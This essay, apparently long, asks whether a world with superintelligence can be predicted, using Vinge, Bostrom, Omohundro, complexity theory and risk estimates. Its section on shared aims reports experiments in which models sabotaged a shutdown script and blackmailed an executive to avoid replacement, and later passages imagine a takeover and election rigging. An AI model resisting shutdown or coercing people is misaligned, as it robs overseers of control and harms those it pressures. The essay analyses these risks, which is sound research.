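In all these futures, software fails to keep up with hardware. Large projects collapse, nobody can make good use of faster chips, and manufacturers stop improving them. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams", and described three ways in which it might continue:

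- **A Return to MADness.** Environmental stress drives states back to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. One "bad afternoon" sends humanity back to the Stone Age, and the survivors gradually die out.
- **The Golden Age.** Population settles at about 3 billion, education spreads, and people live much longer. Vinge thought that the long-lived would take more care of a future they expected to see.
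- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters and recoveries follow one another. The most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools.

He considered the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), which asks how long technological civilisations might last, gives some support to the idea of repeated recovery. It argues that humanity may be able to recover from any collapse short of extinction, and that recovery might be quick compared with the time the Earth will remain habitable. Past societies have often coped with catastrophe by using simpler technology for a while. But the paper also warns that the past may be a poor guide where technology is involved, and it discusses technology in general, not only superintelligence.

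Vinge described a world after a catastrophe in the talk, but that doesn't show he could predict one. He admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst could probably kill everyone. He didn't know how much population and technology each disaster would destroy or how long a recovery would take, and "Who knows?" was a catchphrase of the talk. He compared the problem to medicine, where doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, whereas humanity has only one history to observe. This was one of his reasons for wanting self-sufficient settlements in space, whose inhabitants might one day compare their separate histories by radio.

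People can understand events that they could not have predicted. A reader in 1900 could have followed a novel about the Second World War, because its soldiers and politicians would have behaved like people the reader knew, but hardly anyone in 1900 could have predicted that war. Similarly, a writer can invent an intelligible story about life after a nuclear war and be wrong about nearly everything in it. Vinge's reply gives a good reason to think that people could understand the survivors of an impact. To show that people could also make useful forecasts about the survivors, he would need examples of catastrophes after which knowledge of people was still useful for prediction.

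### Wages after the Black Death

The Black Death is a good case because it killed people and left land, tools and buildings intact. Between 1348 and 1351 the population of England fell from about 4.8 million to about 2.6 million. Anyone who knew that scarce things become expensive could have predicted that workers would earn more.

In southern England, a building labourer's daily wage eventually rose from about 2 pence before the plague to 4 pence by the early fifteenth century. By 1450, when further outbreaks had reduced the population to about 2 million, a day's pay bought roughly twice as much as in the 1340s. The old Malthusian rule, w = A/N with A constant, gives 4.8/2 = 2.4 times as much, so it predicts the direction correctly and the size fairly well.

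It is much worse on timing. The same rule implies that real wages should have risen by 85% as soon as the population fell to 2.6 million, but they hardly rose for about 25 years. Prices went up along with wages, and in 1351 Parliament ordered workers to accept their pre-plague wages. A forecaster would also have needed to know that the plague would return in 1361 and repeatedly after that, because without those later outbreaks the population might have recovered within a few generations.

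The forecast might have failed altogether in Egypt, which also lost a large part of its population. Egyptian farms depended on canals and dykes that needed constant repair. The historian Stuart Borsch argued in 2005 that too few peasants were left to maintain them, so harvests shrank and real wages fell. The economic historians Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller find instead that Egyptian wages rose. If Borsch is right, A fell as well as N, and someone who knew only that workers had become scarce would have made the wrong prediction.

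An impact like Chicxulub would cut A far more than any plague. Suppose half of all people died and darkness reduced what the land could produce by 90%. The rule then gives 0.1/0.5, so the survivors' real wages would fall to a fifth of their old level, even though workers had become scarce. People can calculate this before any asteroid arrives because they know that crops need light and people need food. This supports Vinge's distinction between removing things and adding an actor. After an impact, forecasters would mostly need to work out which of the things they already understood were missing.

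Vinge thought even the Black Death made "barely a nick" in human progress, but his graph makes the plague look smaller than it was. He plotted population against the power of the largest machines, using logarithmic scales for both. The power ranges from the 0.3 kilowatts available to early humans to the 13 gigawatts of the biggest modern power stations. The plague killed perhaps 10% of the world's people. On a logarithmic axis running from 100,000 people to 8 billion, a 10% fall takes up less than 1% of the length. A catastrophe that killed 90% would take up about a fifth.

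Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, makes a similar judgement. He calls even the worst disasters that people have lived through "mere ripples", because they did not determine the long-term fate of the species. A view that broad leaves out both the end of serfdom in England and its tightening in Poland. A graph that shows only population and power is easier to predict than the lives of the people it covers, so history looks steady partly because of what Vinge and Bostrom chose to look at.

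### When a catastrophe lets in a new actor

Over longer periods, a catastrophe can also lead to new forms of life. According to the California Academy of Sciences, lineages that survived the Chicxulub impact spread into areas that had suffered heavy losses, and some began to diversify rapidly. At one well-studied site in Colorado, the weight of the largest mammals rose from about half a kilogram to nearly 50 kg within 700,000 years. Nobody could have foreseen from the impact that whales would appear about 16 million years later, or our own species more than 65 million years later.

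Step 3 of the objection therefore looks doubtful. Over millions of years, an impact does limit prediction, whether or not people call it that. In the 1995 interview, Vinge said the closest analogy to his singularity was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. His singularity is thus more like what eventually followed the Chicxulub impact than the impact itself. The main difference is speed, since he expected machines to produce in months or years a change that took natural selection tens of millions of years.

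A catastrophe can allow a new political power to rise within decades. The war of 602 to 628 between the Roman and Persian empires exhausted both. Arab armies then took Syria and Egypt from the Romans, and by 651 they had destroyed the Persian empire. Neither emperor had good reason to expect this in 628. If an impact weakened every large state at once, a group that nobody now takes seriously might come to rule much of what was left.

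But the Arab conquerors were human. They wanted land, taxes and converts, and they kept many of the officials who had worked for their predecessors. Their new subjects could learn these aims and predict much of what the conquerors would do. People facing a superintelligence might not be able to learn its aims, or might learn them and still fail to foresee its methods.

The asteroid objection refutes the claim that the singularity would be the only event in history whose aftermath people could not predict, but not the weaker and more plausible claim that minds of a new kind would make forecasts unusually unreliable. The rise of mammals is some evidence for the weaker claim, although critics might have cited it as part of the greatest disruption on record.

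### If everyone dies

An asteroid impact and a disaster caused by a superintelligence are easiest to compare when they are equally disruptive. If each would kill every human being, human life could not change more in either case, so any difference in predictability must come from something other than the size of the change.

After the impact, the dust would settle, sunlight would return within years and the sea would slowly warm again. The continents would hardly have moved, and small, unspecialised animals would probably have survived best.

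An asteroid impact and a superintelligence could both end human history, but only the superintelligence would remain to keep changing the world according to a plan. Much would then depend on its goal. Bostrom imagines someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. Somebody who knew that this was the machine's only goal might have predicted that it would try to get more computers, but without knowing the goal, they could not even say whether the Earth would still exist in a thousand years.

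Extinction is also awkward for the strong claim. "There will be no people" is an informative statement about the world after a singularity, and anyone with good reason to expect either that or the opposite would have refuted the strong claim. In 2007 Vinge was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because human minds can function without being connected to a vast network. Asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge answered, "About four hours." He may have been joking about the figure, but his argument that AIs would keep people is a forecast about the world after the singularity.

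In the Wired interview, Vinge considered why astronomers had found no other intelligent life. Other civilisations might have destroyed themselves, or they might have become so strange that nobody could interact with them. He said the second explanation had gained a lot of weight in his mind, but three years later he wrote that self-destruction would explain the silence from space better. An astronomer who heard nothing could not easily tell a dead civilisation from an incomprehensible one, although the dead one's future would be much easier to predict.

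### How likely is each?

In *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk*, the economist Acemoglu (2021) also begins with Chicxulub. He uses it to introduce natural existential risks, those that could kill all or nearly all of humanity, before turning to the risks that people create. He does not compare how well anyone could predict the aftermath.

He then reports estimates from *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the risk to humanity over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from a superintelligence beyond human control, and at 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. These figures are one author's judgements. They put the AI risk at 100,000 times the risk from asteroids and comets. If Ord overestimated the AI risk a thousandfold, it would still be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times his estimate for asteroids and comets.

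Acemoglu disagreed with Ord. He thought superintelligence was unlikely to emerge soon and even less likely to destroy civilisation, and he wanted the public to pay more attention to lost jobs, misinformation and surveillance. AI's progress since 2021 makes it harder to dismiss superintelligence as a distant prospect, but it does not show how dangerous such a system would be.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson earlier mentioned the two dangers together in *The Singularity Is Far*. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as a few should arguably devote theirs to worrying about asteroids. Because those few were already doing so, he thought, everyone else had less need to. Ord's figures would justify dividing the work very differently.

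These odds don't affect whether prediction would fail, because people can know a great deal about the effects of an event that will probably never happen. But the two estimates come from very different evidence. Bostrom noted in 2002 that smaller impacts help researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophic one, whereas most serious existential risks have no precedent. Today's AI systems might count as milder versions of a superintelligence, just as small impacts are milder versions of the Chicxulub impact. However, a large asteroid follows the same laws of motion as a small one, while nobody yet knows which behaviors of today's systems a much more capable one would keep.

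## What can be said about a world that contains superintelligence?

Vinge continued to speculate about the post-human world, although his own argument seemed to put it beyond prediction. In a 1998 email, he wrote that his claim left the form of the post-human environment completely open, and that he liked to speculate about it, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". He was taking part in a debate that Robin Hanson had organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* has the list). Two of the thirteen proposed ways to make predictions. Michael Nielsen, who later co-wrote the main textbook on quantum computing, started from the limits on what any machine will be able to do, and Nick Bostrom started from the goals a machine would have.

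### What physics rules out

Nielsen argued that an uncertain forecast can still be useful if it assigns some futures a higher probability than others. People can begin by ruling out some futures, even if they do not know what technologies will exist.

One of his examples was a signal that travels faster than light. Suppose that it moves at speed u and arrives after a time t. By Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), someone moving in the same direction at speed v measures that time as

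t′ = γt(1 − uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light and γ is a positive number that depends on v. If u is twice c, then t′ is negative for anyone moving at more than half the speed of light. For that person the signal arrives before anybody sends it. With a second transmitter of the same kind, they could reply to a question before anyone had asked it. Nobody has ever observed such a thing, and physicists conclude that no equipment of any design will do it.

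Another example dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A copier would have to turn a particle in state 0 into a pair, 00, and a particle in state 1 into 11. Quantum theory also allows a particle to be in a combination of 0 and 1, and the device's output is then the same combination of its outputs for 0 and for 1. So the copier would produce a combination of 00 and 11. Two copies of the original particle would instead be a combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is a different state. The proof uses only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics.

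Two people can use this limit to protect an encryption key. They exchange the key as a series of quantum states, and no eavesdropper, however intelligent, can copy the states without disturbing them. A superintelligence could still bribe somebody at one end or exploit a fault in the equipment. The limit does not prevent anyone from copying software, because the bits of a program are not unknown quantum states.

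The speed of light also limits how a superintelligence could organise itself. A message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 42 thousandths of a second, even if it travels straight through the planet. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that delay would be like nearly 12 hours. It could not supervise its distant parts from moment to moment, so they would have to make many decisions on their own.

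Physical limits give the firmest predictions anyone can make about a world that contains superintelligence, but the strong claim already makes an exception for what physics rules out. These limits also leave nearly everything else open. In the recent interview *Michael Nielsen*, Dwarkesh reports Nielsen's view that aliens would probably have very different science and technology from ours. If Nielsen is right, two civilisations under the same physical laws can build different machines, so knowing the laws is not enough to predict which machines a superintelligence will build.

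### What VP ≠ VNP limits

Physics also limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of empty space, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough to erase roughly 2¹⁸⁸ bits. A computer that erased one bit for every encryption key it tried would need the Sun's whole output for 3 × 10²⁰ years to try every 256-bit key, a common length.

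But some computer designs avoid erasing bits, a quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a flaw in the cipher might make the search unnecessary. Physics limits how many steps a machine can take. How many steps a problem requires is studied in complexity theory, a branch of computer science.

Nielsen's example from that field was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a network of logic gates from a short description of its wiring. A description that gives each gate a 100-bit address can cover 2¹⁰⁰ gates, about 10³⁰. A theorem from 1965 implies that in the worst cases the work grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. The theorem covers only ordinary programs that make no random choices, although Nielsen wrote that this was proved for quantum computers too.

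Few people will ever need to solve that problem, but the proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 concerns something closer to ordinary mathematics. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, except that half the products in the determinant carry a minus sign. A 13 × 13 table has more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts that find the determinant in about n³ steps, but they never found one for the permanent.

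The theorem is about algebraic circuits, which start from the numbers in the table and some constants, add and multiply them, and can reuse any intermediate result. No such circuit can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. In 2021, three researchers proved a similar result for circuits restricted to a few alternating layers of addition and multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes that result as a foothold on the mountain. The new proof removes the restriction.

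The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exact bound in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The number of steps must be at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this comes to about 3 million steps for n = 1,000, which is fewer than the billion or so that the determinant takes. It does not overtake n³ until n is about 134 million. The best known method for the permanent, by contrast, takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 1,000 is a number with more than 300 digits. So the theorem establishes that the permanent is eventually harder than any fixed power of n, but it does not show that any table people might actually use is out of reach.

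It also applies only to methods that compute the exact answer for every table by adding and multiplying. A program can also, for example, inspect the digits of the numbers and choose its next step accordingly, or it can compute an estimate. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed that a program that makes random choices can estimate the permanent of any table without negative numbers to any desired accuracy, in a number of steps that grows only as a power of n.

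Suppose the table has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is then the number of ways to give each worker a different job. A superintelligence running a factory could estimate that number, but it would rarely need to, because the factory needs only one such assignment and finding one is easy.

### Limits that people only believe in

Most of the limits that would matter in practice are unproved. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. VP ≠ VNP does not settle it, since algebraic circuits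 may be much weaker than ordinary programs.

The proved limits for ordinary logic circuits are tiny. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an important one in a long OpenAI paper on another subject. A circuit that checks a list of n items for repeats needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. If a is 1, a list of a million items requires at least about 20 million gates, which is still small compared with the billions of transistors in a phone chip.

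Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and that neither a person nor a machine will prove it in his lifetime. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, so Fortnow must also be confident that people alone would not find a proof for centuries. The record of similar beliefs supports the objection. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), published on Computational Complexity, lists several assumptions that computer scientists relied on, including a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He was not completely confident that they were true, but thought that nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

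The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether a list of conditions on n switches, each involving three of them, can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst cases grows exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. Impagliazzo and Paturi were in the group that proposed it in 1999, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it by finding faster algorithms, which also disproved its strong form. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Paturi was surprised, while Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

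The disproof does not make large puzzles easy. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates slower-than-exponential growth with 2^√n, though the actual algorithms have different bounds. With 100 switches, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ and 2^√n is 1,024. With 10,000 switches, 2^√n is also about 10³⁰.

Most encryption also depends on problems that people believe to be hard. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. Government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged everyone to upgrade, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A prediction that a superintelligence will be unable to read today's encrypted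 messages relies on the same kind of belief that failed in October. The exception is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that without the key, no amount of computing reveals anything about the message except its length.

Even a proof that a problem is hard would apply only to its worst cases. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of places is as hard as any problem in NP, and the number of possible trips through 24,978 places in Sweden has nearly 99,000 digits. Yet in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer, they proved that his was the shortest. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too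 slow to use, or that P could differ from NP while programs still solved every problem people care about. Complexity theory therefore gives little reason to predict that a superintelligence will fail at any particular practical task.

### Aims that most goals share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot does not fear death, but it cannot play if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that.

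The argument needs four premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how much they help to achieve its goal.
2. It understands that people could switch it off and that resources are useful.
3. For most goals, staying on and having more resources make success more likely.
4. Nothing in the goal, or in the likely consequences, outweighs that advantage.

Let p be the chance that the goal is achieved if the system keeps running, r the chance if it does not, and k the amount by which resisting would itself lower the chance, for example by provoking people. The system has a reason to resist if

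p − r > k.

The value of r is zero for the chess robot, but it equals p for a system whose owners would replace it with an equally good one that had the same goal, so that system has no reason to resist.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the third premise in 2021. In a simple case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to be the best one for the agent's goal, staying on is better in three cases out of four. But developers do not pick a system's goals at random, and they could try to train it to accept shutdown. Turner has since cautioned against treating the theorems as evidence about how trained systems will behave.

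In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that agents' goals are random. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open. He found no tendency towards the other aims that people usually list, and thought the tendencies he did find were weak support for predicting a catastrophe.

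How much a system gains from acquiring resources also depends on the size of its goal. A system that has to deliver one cup of coffee by noon might raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.1% by seizing a power station, but any drawback equivalent to more than a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh that gain. A system that has to prove as many theorems as possible could always use more electricity.

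Experiments have mainly tested whether models try to stay in operation. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple arithmetic problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the models that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced sabotage in other models but did not always eliminate it.

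The sabotage fits Omohundro's argument, because a model can't finish its problems if its computer is turned off. But one sentence about priorities was enough to stop o3 from sabotaging the shutdown, which shows how easily the fourth premise can fail.

An experiment Anthropic published in June 2025 fits the formula above less well. The company gave 16 models, its own and its competitors', control of a fictional firm's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. In one variant, the model had no particular goal and learned that its replacement would share whatever goals it had. By the formula, it had nothing to gain from resisting, yet several models still sometimes resorted to blackmail. They may have been imitating stories about threatened machines or people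 rather than calculating. Anthropic had also designed the scenario to leave them few other options.

These models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and none of the experiments tested whether models gather resources. The best-supported prediction is therefore conditional. If a superintelligence has a large, open-ended goal and nobody has made it willing to accept correction, it will probably try to stay in operation and acquire more resources. Combined with Vingean uncertainty, this gives reason to expect that it will often succeed, by methods nobody can predict. This prediction does not come from physics, so it counts against the strong claim.

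### Bostrom's expansion, competition and end states

In 1998 Bostrom thought it could be predicted with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His forecast follows from the aim of acquiring resources, because nearly all matter and energy are beyond the Earth. The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light years away, so at half the speed of light the expansion would reach it in about 150,000 years.

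The forecast implies a limit on economic growth. If the frontier moves outward at a steady speed v, the volume within reach after t years is (4/3)π(vt)³, which grows at a rate of 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. An economy that doubled every month could therefore not keep doing so by gathering more matter. It would have to get ever more value from each kilogram, and it would eventually slow down.

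The expansion is less certain. A system with a modest goal would not need other stars, and the people who built it might forbid it to leave. But expansion requires only one system whose goals lead it to leave, and over thousands of years there might be many. The forecast also doesn't specify when the expansion would start or what would happen to the people who stayed behind.

Bostrom's prediction about competition was more cautious, because he suspected that there might not be several independent superintelligences. If there were, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, a system might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay a cent for each swap. A rival could give it A for B, C for A, then B for C, and collect three cents every round. Systems that rivals can exploit this way would lose resources or correct the fault, so the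 survivors should have fairly consistent preferences. A single superintelligence without rivals would not face this pressure, and even systems with consistent preferences could want almost anything.

His boldest proposal, which he called the track hypothesis, was that a world with superintelligence will settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when it is built. He reasoned that the builders will choose the superintelligence's values, that it will have no reason to change them, and that it will be powerful enough to make the world fit them. Studying those influential people would then be enough to predict the distant future. He accepted that a superintelligence could end up with values its builders didn't intend, but thought this would require a serious mistake.

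Developers in 2026 cannot simply choose a system's values, because the system learns them in training. Fortune (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". He added that one of the main tools for checking whether models follow their users' intentions was becoming less effective. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that people have "no reason to think we could align" a future superintelligence, meaning give it the values they intend.

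Suppose that one company has a 60% chance of building the first superintelligence, and that any builder's training has a 50% chance of producing the intended values. The end state that the company wants then has a 30% probability. There is also a 50% chance that the system has unintended values, which could not be identified by studying the builders' opinions. The number of possible end states would also no longer be small.

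The builders may also not know what they want. Mowshowitz describes a debate, which he thinks came far too late, about what people would do if they got a superintelligence with the right values. Many participants oppose handing the future over to AI, but he expects strong pressure to do so and has seen no good alternative. Even builders who had chosen a goal, such as maximising pleasure, might not know which arrangement of matter would achieve it or what living in it would be like, as Bostrom pointed out.

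The track hypothesis is also best read as a conditional forecast. If a single system has fixed values and no rivals, its values will shape the long-term future more than anything else does. This is plausible and helps a forecaster know what to look for, but it does not yet provide a list of possible futures.

### Three superintelligences and a nurse in Porto

To compare the methods, suppose that in 2045 three rival companies each run a superintelligence, with millions of copies at work. Each company tried to train its system to be helpful and to obey the law, but nobody is sure how well the training worked. Humans are still alive and still have governments.

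| Method | What it predicts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | No message or machine outruns light | Which machines the systems build |
| Proved limits on computing | No small algebraic circuit finds the permanents of very large tables | Whether the systems can read today's encrypted messages |
| Shared intermediate aims | A system with a large goal tries to stay on and get more chips and electricity | Whether it uses trade, persuasion or force |
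| Economic rationality | The systems have fairly consistent preferences and trade with each other when both gain | Whether they keep agreements with anyone weaker |
| Expansion into space | At least one system eventually sends machines to other stars | When this happens, and what happens on the Earth |
| End states fixed by values | If one system wins, the world moves towards what that system values | Which one wins, and what its training taught it to value |

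A nurse in Porto might want to know whether a hospital will still pay her. Economic reasoning suggests that it will not if a machine does the same work for less, unless patients prefer a human being or the law requires one. None of the six methods covers what patients will prefer or legislators will require. Demand from three systems for more electricity would push up the price she pays for it, but the systems might also build power stations faster than anyone has before, which would push the price down.

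She may want to know whether a court would protect her if one of the systems took her house. A court needs somebody to enforce its rulings. If the training worked, the system would obey. If the training failed and the ruling threatened the system's plans, the argument about shared aims gives a reason to expect the system to resist, but it doesn't show whether the police, the company or another system could overcome that resistance.

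Elections are the hardest case to predict. The companies that trained the superintelligent systems might have trained them to respect elections, and such a system would protect elections better than any human official could. A system with some other large goal would have a reason to keep out of office any candidate who promised to switch it off. It could rig the count, or govern so well through its allies that the candidate lost fairly, and a voter might not be able to tell which had happened.

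## What should people do if they cannot foresee the outcome?

Voters and governments have to make decisions about superintelligence before anyone knows how it will turn out. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, as the strong claim holds, then nobody can know how present actions will affect it, so people have no reason to try to make it go well.

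Decision theory makes this precise. The expected value of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

EV(action) = Σ p(outcome | action) × value(outcome).

Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars either on making AI systems safer or on hospitals. If the strong claim is true, its choice gives no information about the world after the singularity, so each later outcome has the same probability whichever it chooses. The government should therefore compare only the effects before the singularity, which probably favour the hospitals.

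Bostrom's argument shows that people who accept the strong claim cannot consistently recommend steering towards a good outcome. It does not refute the claim itself, because people may be unable to foresee the outcome however badly they need to, just as a sailor lost in fog may have no way to tell which direction leads to land.

His argument still matters to anyone who is unsure whether the claim is true. Let c be the probability that it is true, B the benefit of trying to steer if it is false, and K the cost of trying. Steering is worthwhile if

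(1 − c)B > K.

Someone who is 90% sure of the strong claim should therefore still try to steer if B is more than ten times K. But B could be negative, because people who overrate their own foresight may steer towards something worse.

### "It is the Will of God"

Anders Sandberg complained in the 1990s that many discussions ended with "But we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world!" He compared this to the way believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God", and thought such statements made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, writing that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

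The complaint would be unfair if somebody had proved the strong claim. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a straightedge and compass can trisect every angle, and mathematicians were right to stop looking for one. Nobody has proved anything similar about the world after a singularity. The best evidence for the strong claim would be a long series of careful attempts to say something about that world, all of which failed, and people cannot collect that evidence if they stop trying.

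Vinge did not want people to stop planning. In September 1998 he distinguished three cases for planning purposes: no singularity, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff. He also ranked some scenarios by likelihood, with a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second, though he called betting on them foolish. Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to timing.

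### Christiano's and Hubinger's warnings

The most prominent warnings about AI in 2026 assume that people can predict something about the later world. In a lecture on 9 November, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody could stop them. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text of the lecture. Christiano thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped it would be much lower in practice, but said it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

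He also said that he had no quantitative model and no reference class (a set of similar past cases that would give a base rate), and that any number would be somebody's subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Those figures are lower than his November lecture might suggest. A steady 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so he expected the danger to grow. He gave no new three-year figure in November, so the exact change in his estimate is unknown. He did say that in two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, based on evidence in which he had little confidence.

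In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence produced by AI systems improving themselves. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the companies' messages were marketing before they sold shares to the public. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who does not work for either company, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate".

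These figures measure different things. A takeover could leave most people alive, and a ten-year risk should be higher than a three-year risk of the same event. But all of them concern who will be in charge after the transition, or whether anyone will be alive, so someone who accepts the strong claim can neither endorse them nor call them exaggerated. Nor can they endorse or dismiss promises that superintelligence will cure diseases and make everyone rich.

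People sometimes use unpredictability only as an argument against fear. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, that every particular outcome was a distant possibility, and that "we should take the plunge". Scott Alexander, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 33%, called this the safe uncertainty fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen is right that any very specific future is unlikely, but extinction includes many possible futures. If 100,000 of a million equally likely futures contain no people, the chance of extinction is 10%, even though each future has a chance of one in a million.

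A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a LessWrong post, observed that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. It is unclear where they would meet, because someone completely ignorant of the future has no reason to prefer one way of dividing up the outcomes over another. Treating extinction and survival as equally likely gives a 50% risk of extinction. If survival is split into rich and poor futures, and all three outcomes are treated as equally likely, the risk is 33%.

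Nielsen argues in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* that anyone who gives a very high or very low probability implies that they understand a good deal about why the event will or will not happen. He imagines a determined sceptic who gives human-level AI within 100 years a 10% chance, rapid self-improvement after that another 10%, and a transformed world after that 20%. Multiplying these gives 1 in 500, which he still considers a serious possibility. The same calculation for his extreme enthusiast gives just over 70%. A reader objected that the low figure depends partly on the number of steps, since anyone can split a step in two and multiply by another small number. Nielsen answered that splitting a step correctly leaves its total probability unchanged.

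### Three futures and two policies

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know how likely the outcomes are or cannot list them all. An example with Vinge's three cases shows how they might choose. A government can let companies build AI as fast as possible or make them pass safety checks before they train each larger system. The values below are invented, with 0 for a world as good as today's.

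| Future | Fast | Checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No singularity | 10 | 8 |
| Soft takeoff | 100 | 70 |
| Hard takeoff | −100 | −20 |

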